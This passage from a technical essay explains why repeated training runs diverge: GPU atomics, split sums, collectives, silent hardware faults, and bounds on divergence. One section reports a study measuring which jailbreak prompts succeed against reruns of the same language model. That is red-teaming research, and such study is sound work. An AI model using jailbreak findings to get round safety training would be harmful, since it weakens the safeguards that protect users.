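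According to Thinking Machines, none of the kernels in a language model's forward pass, which computes its predictions, has this problem. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, often does, especially in attention. Attention lets tokens exchange information. Each token has a query, a key and a value, and the network compares each query with the keys and sums the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. In the backward pass, each key's gradient sums contributions from many queries, and each query's gradient sums contributions from many keys. If a kernel gives each of the GPU's processors one block of keys, each processor can finish its key gradients alone. But the pieces of each query's gradient end up on different processors, and fast kernels merge them with atomics. *DASH* (2026), which develops faster ways to merge them in a fixed order, reports that the fixed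 order can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

Which sums need atomics depends on how the kernel divides the work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on its own model, describes a sparse form of attention that used atomics to sum the gradients of the keys and values. Another common case is scatter-add, which adds values into positions given by a list. Training can use it to add up the gradients for a word that occurs many times in a batch. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty GPUs at the company ByteDance, reports that repeated runs of a scatter-add on the same inputs gave results up to about 0.003 above or below their mean.

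Searching the code for atomic additions misses some sources of nondeterminism. In mixture-of-experts models, several GPUs may send tokens to the same buffer at once. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the senders negotiated where to write, so the tokens' positions could change from run to run, and so could the order of a later sum.

*Split reductions* are another source. A matrix multiplication with few outputs and long sums leaves most of a GPU idle, so libraries use a method called split-K, which cuts each sum into pieces and gives them to different processors. DeepSeek needed it for a multiplication with an output dimension of only 24. The result varies between repeats if the GPU adds the partial sums in whatever order they finish. Adding them in a fixed order makes the result repeatable, but it still depends on where the library made the cuts, which depends on the shape of the matrices. Giving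 each GPU more tokens at a time can move the cuts.

NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, is closed-source, and NVIDIA does not fully disclose these choices, but Yang and colleagues found a way to measure them. In one test they summed 576 products, all zero except for 2⁻¹⁵ at the start and an adjacent +1024 and −1024 further along. If the large pair is in the same piece as the small number, the small number is lost to rounding when +1024 is added, and the total is 0. When they moved the pair to position 192, the small number survived because the pair now cancelled in a separate piece. It vanished again when the pair straddled positions 383 and 384. So cuBLAS had split the sum into three pieces of 192.

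The library may also switch to a different kernel. cuBLAS chooses one based on the shape of the matrices, so the result for one input can depend on how many other inputs are in the batch. A kernel without this dependence has *batch invariance*. Autotuners, such as the PyTorch feature that picks kernels by timing, can choose differently on each repeat. Some differences between kernels don't affect the result. Loading data further ahead, for instance, changes when the numbers arrive but not the order in which the kernel adds them. But an ordinary autotuner cannot identify which of its hundreds of candidates agree bit for bit. Yang and colleagues also warn about driver updates. Some programs leave the last stage of compilation to the GPU's driver, so a new driver can change a program's arithmetic even if nobody has edited the program.

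Three more differences come from the hardware or the compiler and don't appear when the same compiled program runs again on the same kind of chip. The first is the *fused multiply-add*, which computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end, while separate operations round the product and then the sum. For example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088, so the fused version gives 0.0088. The separate version rounds the product to 5.61 and gives 0.01. Donaghy and colleagues found that compilers choose between the two differently for different chips.

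*Subnormal* numbers are too close to zero for the format's normal representation, below about 10⁻³⁸ in the 32-bit format. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default.

*Tensor cores*, the units in a GPU that multiply small matrices, add a fixed number of products to the running total at once (eight on NVIDIA's A100 with 16-bit inputs), so the number of roundings also depends on the chip. Yang and colleagues found that two matrix instructions on the same NVIDIA chip gave identical bits for 16-bit inputs but not for 8-bit ones. For the 4-bit format that Rhyner and colleagues study, the specification leaves the order, precision and rounding of the sums to the manufacturer. Fixing the order of additions is therefore not enough to make chips from two manufacturers give identical results.

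Training runs can diverge even on chips from the same manufacturer. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, the same seed and deterministic operations switched on, and the runs still diverged. One reason they give is that GPUs have different numbers of processors, so software divides the same multiplication differently to keep every processor busy.

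### Across GPUs

Large runs also have to divide their sums between GPUs. *Tensor parallelism* splits a single matrix multiplication, so each GPU may compute only part of every sum in it. *Data parallelism* gives each GPU a share of the batch and then adds up the GPUs' gradients. *Context parallelism* splits a long text, so each GPU holds only some of the keys and values that attention sums over. Changing the number of GPUs in any of these changes where the sums are split. Rhyner and colleagues also include micro-batching, in which a GPU processes its share of the batch in portions and adds up the portions' gradients. The portion size changes the order of addition even if the number of GPUs stays the same.

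The number format affects how visibly two runs differ. When Rhyner and colleagues compared tensor-parallel runs on two and four GPUs, 18 times as many next-token predictions changed in the 4-bit format as in bfloat16.

Sometimes the layout changes more than the rounding. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging tool that compares two training runs bit for bit, and applies it to an open-source program whose loss changed with the degree of tensor parallelism. The program had padded the model's vocabulary to a different size for each setting, so the runs were training slightly different networks.

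Once each GPU has its partial sum, a *collective* operation combines them. If eight GPUs each held one of the eight numbers above, adding them in order round a ring, from the first GPU to the last, would give 1, and combining neighbours in a tree would give 2.9. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, chooses the method based on the size of the message, the number of GPUs and the layout of the network. Zheng and colleagues point out that a failed network card or a drop in bandwidth can make NCCL change its method, so two runs on the same cluster can differ even with the same settings. When they trained with the same configuration on five network layouts, the losses differed by up to about 0.01 within 100 steps.

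A weight's position in the message can also affect the order in which the GPUs' contributions to that weight are added, because a ring normally starts different sections of the message at different GPUs. Training software packs gradients into messages called *buckets*. Rhyner and colleagues note that restarting on a different number of GPUs can rebuild the buckets and so change that order.

### Data, random draws and sampled text

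The number of workers can change the order of the data, and Donaghy and colleagues add that each worker typically has its own random generator, queue and part of the files. Python's built-in hash function is a less obvious source of variation. By default, it gives different values for the same text each time a program starts, so a loader that uses it to shuffle files will produce a new order on every run, even with the same seed.

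Restarting a run can also make it diverge. To continue exactly, a program has to restore the weights, its position in the data, the state of its random generators and the optimizer's counters. In one case at ByteDance, Zhou and colleagues traced an immediate divergence to two saved items with the same name, which reset the optimizer's step counter to zero.

The random draws can change with the layout as well as with the kind of chip. An NVIDIA GPU spreads its random generator over thousands of parallel lanes, and which lane draws which number depends on how the program divides the work. Dropout, a method that disables random units during training, can then disable different units under the same seed, which is a much larger change than a rounding error.

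It also affects *stochastic rounding*, which some low-precision training uses. The machine rounds 101.4 to 101 with probability 60% and to 102 with probability 40%, instead of always rounding it to 101. This makes the average correct and keeps small updates from vanishing every time. But the result of an addition now depends on a random draw as well as on the order, so fixing the order of every sum doesn't make two runs match if their draws differ.

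Reinforcement learning can turn rounding differences into different training data. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To pick each token, a program compares a random number with the model's probabilities. If the number falls very close to the boundary between two tokens, a change in the last bit of a probability can select a different token. The rest of the answer may then differ too, so the two runs train on different texts.

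The software that writes the answers is usually separate from the software that trains on them, and the two use different kernels and layouts. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found a large gap between the probabilities that the two computed. This matters because many methods weight each token by

(probability according to the training software) / (probability according to the sampling software)

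which should be exactly 1 when both have the same weights. If rounding moves it away from 1, the program treats the answers as if a slightly different model had written them. A theorem that assumes the model learns from its own samples then doesn't quite describe the run.

### What the first difference reveals

Finding the first value that differs between two runs is more useful for explaining why they diverged than comparing their final weights. Almost every number differs by the end of training, so the final weights give little evidence of the cause.

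| Source | Same machines and layout | New layout | New hardware | Where it first shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Varies | Varies | Varies | Gradients of attention or word vectors |
| Split sums, merged in a fixed order | Same | Varies if matrix shapes change | Can vary | Output of one multiplication |
| Kernel picked by timing | Can vary | Can vary | Varies | Output of the operation whose kernel changed |
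| Fused multiply-add, subnormals, tensor cores | Same | Same unless the kernel changes | Varies | Almost any operation |
| Tensor or context parallelism | Same | Varies | Same unless kernels change | Output of a split layer |
| Collective method and buckets | Can vary with the network | Varies | Can vary | Combined gradients, although each GPU's own gradients match |
| Data order | Same if all loader state is fixed | Often varies | Same | The batch, before any arithmetic |
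| Random draws and stochastic rounding | Same if all generator state is fixed | Can vary | Varies | Starting weights, dropout or rounded values |
| Sampled training text | Can vary | Varies | Varies | A token in an answer |

Zhou and colleagues used this approach on 20 production problems at ByteDance. In 13 of them, the runs differed in the first step. The three latest differences appeared at steps 3,080, 4,232 and 4,955. Comparing a few steps therefore catches most causes, but it can miss those that appear only with unusual data or a rare event.

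The difference at step 3,080 came from a *race condition*, a bug in which one thread uses memory while another is still working on it. The bug was in a kernel that computed gradients for word vectors. It occurred only for rare patterns of tokens and corrupted a few rows on one of more than a thousand GPUs. One step later the loss was off by 0.00001. Engineers spent five days repeating the run and swapping kernels without finding the cause. Races look like ordinary nondeterminism, but a theorem that allows any order of addition may not cover them. A thread that reads half-finished data can produce a number that no order of addition would give.

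### Hardware that silently gets it wrong

Even when the program is correct, a chip can produce a wrong result without any warning. This hardware error is called *silent data corruption*, and no software setting can prevent it.

Silent corruption is fairly common in the largest runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites reports from Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and finding 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. This rate is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. At the same rate, a run the size of Open-1B, which took about 32,000 GPU-hours, would have roughly a 1.6% chance of an incident.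 These figures count only the incidents that the monitoring caught. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure, so a developer who relied on crashes and error messages would have missed the other 15.

Most of these errors seem to come from damaged chips rather than from one-off events such as cosmic rays. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes them mainly to hidden defects that appear under certain conditions or after enough wear. All the incidents Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same devices. Testing GPUs before a run catches only some of these defects. Only a quarter of the defects Zheng and colleagues studied turned up before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, partly because many chips fail only with particular kernels and input values.

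The errors are also hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and the loss diverged in only one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. One output should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the chip occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from one checkpoint, of which at least six had sudden jumps in the loss, at different steps each time. So two matching runs are weak evidence that the hardware is sound, particularly if both used the same machines.

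An error can do lasting harm even if it barely affects the loss at first. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training two small language models, corrupting 100,000 numbers in one part of the network at 1% of the steps. Errors in the values that attention adds up caused large jumps in the loss, which mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end. Attention converts the match between queries and keys into proportions that add up to 1, so an error there can't make the output enormous, but it can make the network attend to the wrong tokens, and later updates build on that. For comparison, the final losses of repeated runs without injected errors differed by less than 0.0005.

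Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, likewise found effects ranging from what looks like harmless numerical noise to lasting changes in the weights. The difference matters for a theorem because a proof that allows for rounding can bound the error of each addition, whatever the order, but a flipped sign has no such bound. A worst-case theorem that allowed for any hardware error would be as empty as one about noisy training, since almost any file could be an output.

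A hash comparison can expose a silent error, but only if the repeat run uses healthy hardware and nothing else has changed the bits. Users and engineers rarely have a second cluster of the same size, so they may repeat a run on fewer GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found that the loss differed more between runs on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs than between runs on 64 GPUs with and without a faulty one.

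## How far runs diverge and when a proof can tolerate it

A developer whose training runs don't match can fix every execution choice so that they do, or prove that the theorem's conclusion holds despite the differences. The second approach doesn't slow training, and it can cover a model trained years ago on ordinary software. But it requires a limit on how far rounding can make two runs diverge, and whether a useful limit exists depends mainly on the shape of the loss.

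### When rounding errors die out

Take two runs with the same starting weights and the same batches, on machines that round differently. Let d_t be the distance between their weights after t steps, and let e be the largest distance by which rounding can displace the weights in one step. Suppose also that the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward in every direction like a bowl, with a curvature of at least m and at most M everywhere. (If the batches vary, each batch's loss needs this shape.)

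On such a loss, gradient descent pulls the two runs towards each other. If the learning rate η is at most 1/M, an exact step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − ηm. Rounding can then add e in each run:

d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηm) d_t + 2e

Since d_0 = 0, applying this repeatedly gives a geometric series:

d_t ≤ 2e [1 + (1 − ηm) + (1 − ηm)² + …] ≤ 2e / (ηm)

The bound does not depend on the number of steps. With e = 10⁻⁷, η = 0.1 and m = 0.1, the runs stay within 2 × 10⁻⁵ of each other.

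Logistic regression, a classifier that scores each input by a weighted sum, has such a loss if the developer adds a penalty on large weights. A penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of the weight vector gives m = 0.1. If every input has length at most 1, the two models' scores for any input then differ by at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. Zhang and Chu (2026) point out in *Same Model, Different People* that a yes-or-no decision can flip only if its score is no farther from the threshold than the numerical error. So the two models agree on every input that scores more than 2 × 10⁻⁵ from the threshold, and a theorem holds for both if it guarantees a wider margin than that.

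The limit on the gap depends on the number format as well as the loss. Storing a weight vector of length 1 in 32-bit format can displace it by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. In bfloat16 the displacement can reach 0.004, which raises the limit to about 0.8, nearly the length of the vector.

### Theorems about real numbers

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, give an early example of a theorem that ignores rounding. They wrote a training program called Certigrad in the proof assistant Lean and proved that the gradients it samples are unbiased, meaning they equal the true gradient on average. The proof assumes infinite-precision real numbers. To run the program, they replaced these with floating-point numbers, which they admit "technically invalidates the specification". They also used an ordinary library, Eigen, for the matrix operations,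 so the theorem depended on Eigen computing the functions they had reasoned about.

Selsam and colleagues argue that rounding errors are well understood and quite different from the mistakes they wanted to catch, such as a wrong sign in a formula. That is a fair defence of a method for finding bugs, and a model they trained this way learned as well as the same model in TensorFlow. But as with the perceptron theorem, the result doesn't cover a floating-point run until someone accounts for rounding in the proof, and doing so can change the conclusion.

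Take a theorem that limits how far one training example can shift the weights, applied to the logistic regression above with all n examples in every batch. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 2/n. The same geometric series gives

exact arithmetic: shift ≤ 2 / (nm)

with rounding: shift ≤ 2 / (nm) + 2e / (ηm)

For a million examples, both terms are 2 × 10⁻⁵, so rounding doubles the bound. For 100 million examples, the first term falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷ but the rounding term stays the same, so the bound is about 100 times the one in the real-number theorem. Some privacy methods add noise to the finished weights in proportion to this shift, so a developer who took the shift from the real-number theorem would add far too little noise for the proof to hold.

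These are worst cases. Real rounding errors partly cancel, but anyone who relies on the cancellation has to prove that too.

### Why the bound fails for neural networks

If the loss is convex but may be flat in places, m is zero and old errors no longer shrink. A gradient step still doesn't enlarge them, so they merely add up:

d_T ≤ 2eT

After 10,000 steps with e = 10⁻⁷, the gap is at most 0.002, which some theorems can still absorb.

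Neural networks generally don't have convex losses. Suppose a developer knows only that the loss is smooth, in the sense that the gradients at two points differ by at most M times the distance between the points. A step can then push the runs apart instead of pulling them together:

d_{t+1} ≤ (1 + ηM) d_t + 2e

d_T ≤ 2e [(1 + ηM)^T − 1] / (ηM)

With ηM = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the growth factor is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁴³. For e = 10⁻⁷, the limit on the gap is then 3 × 10³⁸, close to the largest number the 32-bit format can hold, so the bound is true but too large to be useful.

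More precise arithmetic barely helps. Each extra decimal digit divides e by ten, which only delays the bound from reaching a given value by about 231 steps. These formulas cover only the plain update, so optimizers that keep running averages, such as Adam, need a separate analysis.

An upper bound doesn't show that real runs diverge this much, or at all, so the rest of the case is experimental.

### What happens to real runs

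Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of variation at a time. For each source, they trained an image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. When only the starting weights changed, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, and any two models disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. When only the order of operations inside NVIDIA's neural-network library changed, the figures were 0.22 points and 10.5%.

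They then removed all of these sources and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the format allows. Accuracy still varied across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three, but ended at 90.0% and 90.12%. Despite similar final accuracies, models from such pairs typically disagreed on about one image in ten (10.6%).

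The results of the same test on linear models fit the convex bounds well. A one-bit change altered none of the models' predictions on the test images. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports a similar result with the starting weights, data order and data augmentation all fixed. Predictions still differed between runs on hardware whose arithmetic varied from run to run, but not between runs on a CPU.

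A later experiment found that a small change to a network has the most effect at the start of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network at different points in training, altered the copy, and trained both on identical batches with deterministic arithmetic. They then blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose in between. A large rise, or barrier, means that the two networks have settled into separate low regions of the loss. Altering a single weight at the start reliably produced a high barrier. The same alteration 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and halfway through, only very large changes had any effect.

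Reordering the neurons to align the two networks didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks compute different functions rather than the same function with its neurons in a different order. The distance between their weights grew, but the growth wasn't exponential throughout training, contrary to the simple linear theory.

Summers and Dinneen found that exact arithmetic is needed beyond the first few hundred steps. When they trained networks identically for 50 of 500 passes through the data before letting a source of randomness vary, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when it varied from the start. This is compatible with the result from Kwok and colleagues, who made a single change, whereas a cluster that adds numbers in a varying order makes a new change at every step.

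The best measurements for language models come from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). Chang, Kuo and colleagues started billion-weight models from identical bits, with the same seed, code and GPU type. After one step, nearly all of the weight arrays differed, by 0.00025% of the weights' overall length. After 100 steps the gap was 2%, an average growth of 9% per step. The paper cites several earlier studies that found divergence with every seed fixed, including Zhuang and colleagues' 2022 study of training tools.

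The gap levelled off instead of continuing to grow at that rate, which would have made it as large as the weights themselves within about 45 more steps. By step 2,500, a full rerun was about 85% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be, and by the end of training, at step 69,369, it was 94% as far. So the exponential formula greatly overstates the final distance, but fixing the seed kept the weights only slightly closer than changing it would have.

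### When the variance is harmless

Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* makes the best case for not worrying about differences between runs. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, and the best scored 1.4 points above the worst on the test set. But a high score on one set of images barely predicted a better score on new ones. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

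The explanation is that the networks make their errors almost independently. Each test image behaves like a biased coin, which some fixed share of the networks gets wrong, so with enough images the differences average out. If ε_i is that share for image i, independent errors on n images would give the accuracy a variance of

(1/n²) Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Only the excess variance reflects real differences in quality, and its square root, √(0.149² − 0.145²), is about 0.03 points.

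This small spread between runs is reassuring for a theorem about average error. If a procedure must stay below 5% error and its runs average 4.8%, a standard deviation of 0.03 points leaves a margin of more than six standard deviations. But this is evidence about one procedure on one task, and it doesn't prove that the spread would be as small for others.

Jordan also found that the argument stops working when the test images come from a different source than the training images, because the real differences between runs are then larger. For 1,000 networks trained on photographs, the true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on similar photographs and by 0.257 points on sketches. Fine-tuning can be unstable too. When the language model BERT-large was fine-tuned 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same, the true standard deviation was about 2 points, ten times that of its smaller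 version.

And an average leaves a lot of room. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, they can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. For any group of inputs,

error rate within the group ≤ overall error rate / share of inputs in the group

so a model with 1% error could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the inputs. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) cites an experiment in which measures of fairness between groups varied by up to 12.6% across models that were identical in theory.

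Training makes the differences this large because each step's rounding errors feed into the next, thousands of times over, whereas a rounding error in a finished model passes through the network once. Zhang and Chu tested a language model on decisions about matters such as lending and hospital care, keeping its weights fixed and changing only the arithmetic used to run it. Accurate 32-bit arithmetic changed none of 204,204 decisions on three kinds of GPU. A coarser format changed 41 on one GPU and 39 on another. None of these changes altered a fairness verdict under the audit's main tests.

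Language models show the same split between averages and individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in the loss, and both were among the ten runs at the largest size. Anyone proving a theorem that allows a 5% chance of failure would have to explain why such runs are rarer than two in ten or why they still count as good.

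### Refusals after the same training

Chang and colleagues measured which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeed against which model, which is closer to what a safety guarantee usually covers than accuracy on ordinary questions. They took a published billion-weight model and pretrained it twice more from its original seed. They then gave each version the same safety training, with the examples in four different orders, and collected 20 responses from every resulting model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they correlated the prompts' success rates, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

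| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained file | 0.985 |
| Code, data, seed and GPU type, but separate pretraining runs | 0.851 |
| Code and data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Repeating the seed recovered only about a fifth of the agreement that comes from sharing the file. On harmless prompts, which models sometimes refuse by mistake, repeating the seed did not detectably increase agreement. This disagreement did not show up in the loss on held-out text. After the first 10,000 steps, the two reruns stayed within 0.011 of the average of the published runs, while the published runs differed from that average by up to 0.008.

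The exact figures may not carry over to other models, because they come from reruns of a single seed and the largest models had a billion weights. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, but when people labelled a sample of the responses, there was still a gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that didn't. The seed also mattered in a wider comparison across 25 sets of training data. The attack that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another seed in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when the two shared a pretrained file.

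So a user who can't obtain a developer's weights, and who follows the training recipe and tests the copy for jailbreaks, learns mostly about the copy. A theorem that covers every run of the recipe would avoid this problem, but it would have to hold for models that fail on noticeably different prompts. Such a theorem could plausibly show that "at most 2% of these prompts succeed", but a claim about any particular prompt would be much harder to prove.

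### Reproducing Olmo 3 by its scores

In September 2026, Amirkhanyan and colleagues described the largest test so far of what a match in scores means. They retrained Olmo 3 7B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), on Google's TPU chips with different software. Ai2 had published its data, code, checkpoints and logs, so they could begin from Ai2's starting weights. With those weights loaded, their program and Ai2's gave the same most likely next token 98.75% of the time. Training then ran for 1.41 million steps on 5.93 trillion tokens, and the loss followed Ai2's published curve to the end.

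They aimed to match the metrics rather than the exact bits. At about step 1.05 million they lost three quarters of their chips and continued on the rest, and a check for identical bits would probably have failed there even if the program was correct. A bug in the data loader had made the new run look better than the original, but they caught it because scores on held-out text showed that the new model was memorizing its training data.

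But the results also matched despite deliberate changes to the recipe. The replication used one smooth learning-rate schedule where Ai2 had joined two, and it used the publicly released version of the data mix. In a separate check over 50,000 steps, a run from different starting weights also followed the curve closely. In the notation w = A(D, r, e), these are changes to A, D and r, and none of them made the comparison fail. A verifier who accepts a model because its scores match the recipe's would therefore also accept models from other recipes, including ones that the theorem doesn't cover.

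### Choosing whether to remove the variation

Removing the variation between runs is rarely worth the effort for a theorem about average error on familiar inputs, because the runs differ by hundredths of a point and a user can test the model file directly.

A proof can also realistically tolerate variation between runs when the part of training that matters is strongly convex. A developer can freeze a large network, identify it by its hash and train only a final linear layer with a penalty on large weights. The bound 2e/(ηm) then applies to that layer, however chaotic the original pretraining was. If the frozen network's outputs differ between the two runs, the developer must include those differences in e. The theorem covers only the last layer, and any fault in the frozen network remains.

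No general bound of this kind is small enough to help with theorems about how a fully trained network behaves on particular inputs. For those, the developer has to make the arithmetic exact or check the property on the file itself. Making the arithmetic *nearly* exact helps very little, since a change in the last bit of one weight causes about as much variation as leaving all the other sources of nondeterminism uncontrolled. A developer who removes all but one source may still end up with a model as different as one trained from a new seed.

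If making all of training exactly reproducible is impractical, the results on refusals suggest doing so for pretraining, or at least starting every later stage from the same pretrained file. Models that shared a pretrained file responded to jailbreaks almost identically even though they saw the safety examples in different orders. Sharing a file tends to keep models similar but doesn't guarantee a limit on how far they diverge, as the unstable fine-tuning of BERT-large shows. Kwok and colleagues also found that longer pretraining sometimes made language models more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning.

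## Making a run repeat itself on the same machines

The easiest kind of exactness to achieve is run-to-run determinism, where the machines and the parallelism layout stay the same. A developer who wants it has to remove every source of variation that can act on an unchanged cluster, usually in this order:

1. Pin the software versions and the kernels.
2. Turn off autotuning.
3. Replace atomic additions with sums in a fixed order.
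4. Fix the method by which GPUs combine their results.
5. Fix the data stream and save its state in every checkpoint.
6. Run the job twice and compare hashes step by step.

### Switches and what they miss

AMD recommends using the same container image (a packaged copy of the libraries a program needs), the same version of its GPU software and the same commit of the training code for every run. The GPU driver is normally outside the container, so the developer has to pin its version separately.

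Settings handle much of the next three steps. NVIDIA's *Determinism in Deep Learning*, a 2019 talk, traced varying results in image networks to atomic additions and autotuning, and offered one switch that dealt with both. Software for training language models has more parts, many with their own switch. The table lists the main switches for PyTorch, NVIDIA's training program Megatron, and AMD's Primus, which can run Megatron on AMD chips.

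| Setting | Software | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | PyTorch | Uses repeatable versions of operations, and stops with an error where none exists |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | PyTorch | Stops PyTorch from choosing convolution kernels by timing them |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | NVIDIA's matrix library | Fixes the library's scratch memory, so that work running in parallel doesn't change its choice of method |
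| `--deterministic-mode` | Megatron | Uses deterministic kernels, and refuses to start with certain faster ones |
| `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` | NVIDIA's Transformer Engine | Forbids kernels whose results vary |
| `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` | Communication library | Always combines the GPUs' results round a ring |
| `PRIMUS_DETERMINISTIC=1` | Primus | Applies the two settings above, and turns off autotuning, PyTorch's compiler and atomic additions in AMD's matrix library |

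PyTorch's error message points to operations that the developer would otherwise have to hunt for. But PyTorch can only raise the error for operations it has been programmed to check. Large models often use custom kernels, which the switches don't control.

AMD found this when it ran a small version of DeepSeek-V4 with both Megatron's and Primus's deterministic modes on. Two runs still differed because of two custom kernels in the backward pass. The configuration that did repeat turns off fifteen custom features and uses a plain form of attention that stores a score for every pair of tokens. For a million-token text, each attention head (one of many that a layer runs in parallel) would store 10¹² scores, which take up two terabytes in a 16-bit format. AMD therefore recommends this configuration only for checking correctness on short texts. An automatic test now fails whenever someone adds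 a custom kernel to the model without adding it to the list.

DeepSeek rewrote its kernels instead. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each processor on a GPU now adds its attention gradients into its own buffer, and the GPU then sums the buffers in a fixed order. For the mixture-of-experts layers, each GPU determines the order of its tokens before sending them and writes them to its own part of the receiving buffer. Where a multiplication still needs split sums, one kernel writes the partial sums and a second adds them in a fixed order. DeepSeek calls the overhead of these kernels minimal but gives no percentage.

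Fixing the ring doesn't make the sums between GPUs fully repeatable, because the order of the GPUs round the ring can still depend on the network. The developer therefore has to keep the same arrangement of machines. DeepSeek uses a different method for the gradients of its mixture-of-experts layers, in which each GPU collects all the gradients for its own share of the weights and then adds them locally in 32-bit format. DeepSeek chose this for accuracy, but it also lets the program set the order of addition. Each GPU rounds these gradients stochastically before the exchange, so a repeat also needs the same random draws.

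### Why the attention backward pass costs most

Most operations can be made repeatable with little loss of speed. *DASH* explains that normalization and the forward pass of attention usually do each sum within one block of threads, which fixes the order of the additions. Matrix multiplications in training are usually large enough to keep a GPU busy without splitting sums across blocks. The attention backward pass is harder to make repeatable because different processors compute the pieces of each query's gradient. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* lists fast versions of this pass among the kernels whose results vary by default.

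FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, has a deterministic mode in which processors add their pieces in a set order, which makes them wait for each other. Suppose four processors each hold one block of keys, and the text has four blocks of queries. In a language model, a query uses only the keys of its own token and earlier ones, so all four query blocks use processor 1's keys, but only the last uses processor 4's. If processor 1 works through the query blocks from first to last, it reaches the fourth block at the end. Processor 4 has finished computing its only piece long before then, but can't add it until processors 1, 2 and 3 have added theirs.

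*DASH* makes every processor start with the last query block. Processor 4 then adds its piece after a short wait and moves on to the next attention head. In a simplified model with n processors and many heads, this cuts the time per head by nearly half, from about n(c + r) to about (n + 1)(c + r)/2, where c is the time to compute a piece and r is the time to add it. The measured gain was smaller. On NVIDIA's H800 GPUs, the paper's schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

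*DASH* reports that the deterministic mode reduces this operation's throughput by up to 37.9%, which makes the operation take 1.61 times as long. If the operation normally accounts for 15% of a training step, the whole step then takes about 9% longer. Thinking Machines mention a version that avoids atomic additions by computing some values twice, which requires 40% more arithmetic.

Another solution is to make the order irrelevant. Achanta (2026), in *FoldAttention*, rounds each piece to a whole multiple of a small unit and adds the multiples as integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so every order gives the same bits. For example, the eight numbers that added up to 1, 2.9 or 3.2 in different orders become, in units of a tenth,

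1010 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 3 − 1000 = 30

which is 3.0 however the machine groups them.

The kernel has to choose the unit before the addition starts. From the largest values in its inputs, it computes a bound B on the sum of the pieces' absolute values. It then converts each piece g_c to an integer

G_c = round(α g_c), with α = 2^(30 − ⌈log₂ B⌉)

and divides the total of the integers by α. With C pieces, the error is at most C · B · 2⁻³⁰. For 100 pieces this is about 9 × 10⁻⁸ of B, close to the error of a single 32-bit addition of that size. But if B is much larger than the actual gradient, the relative error grows.

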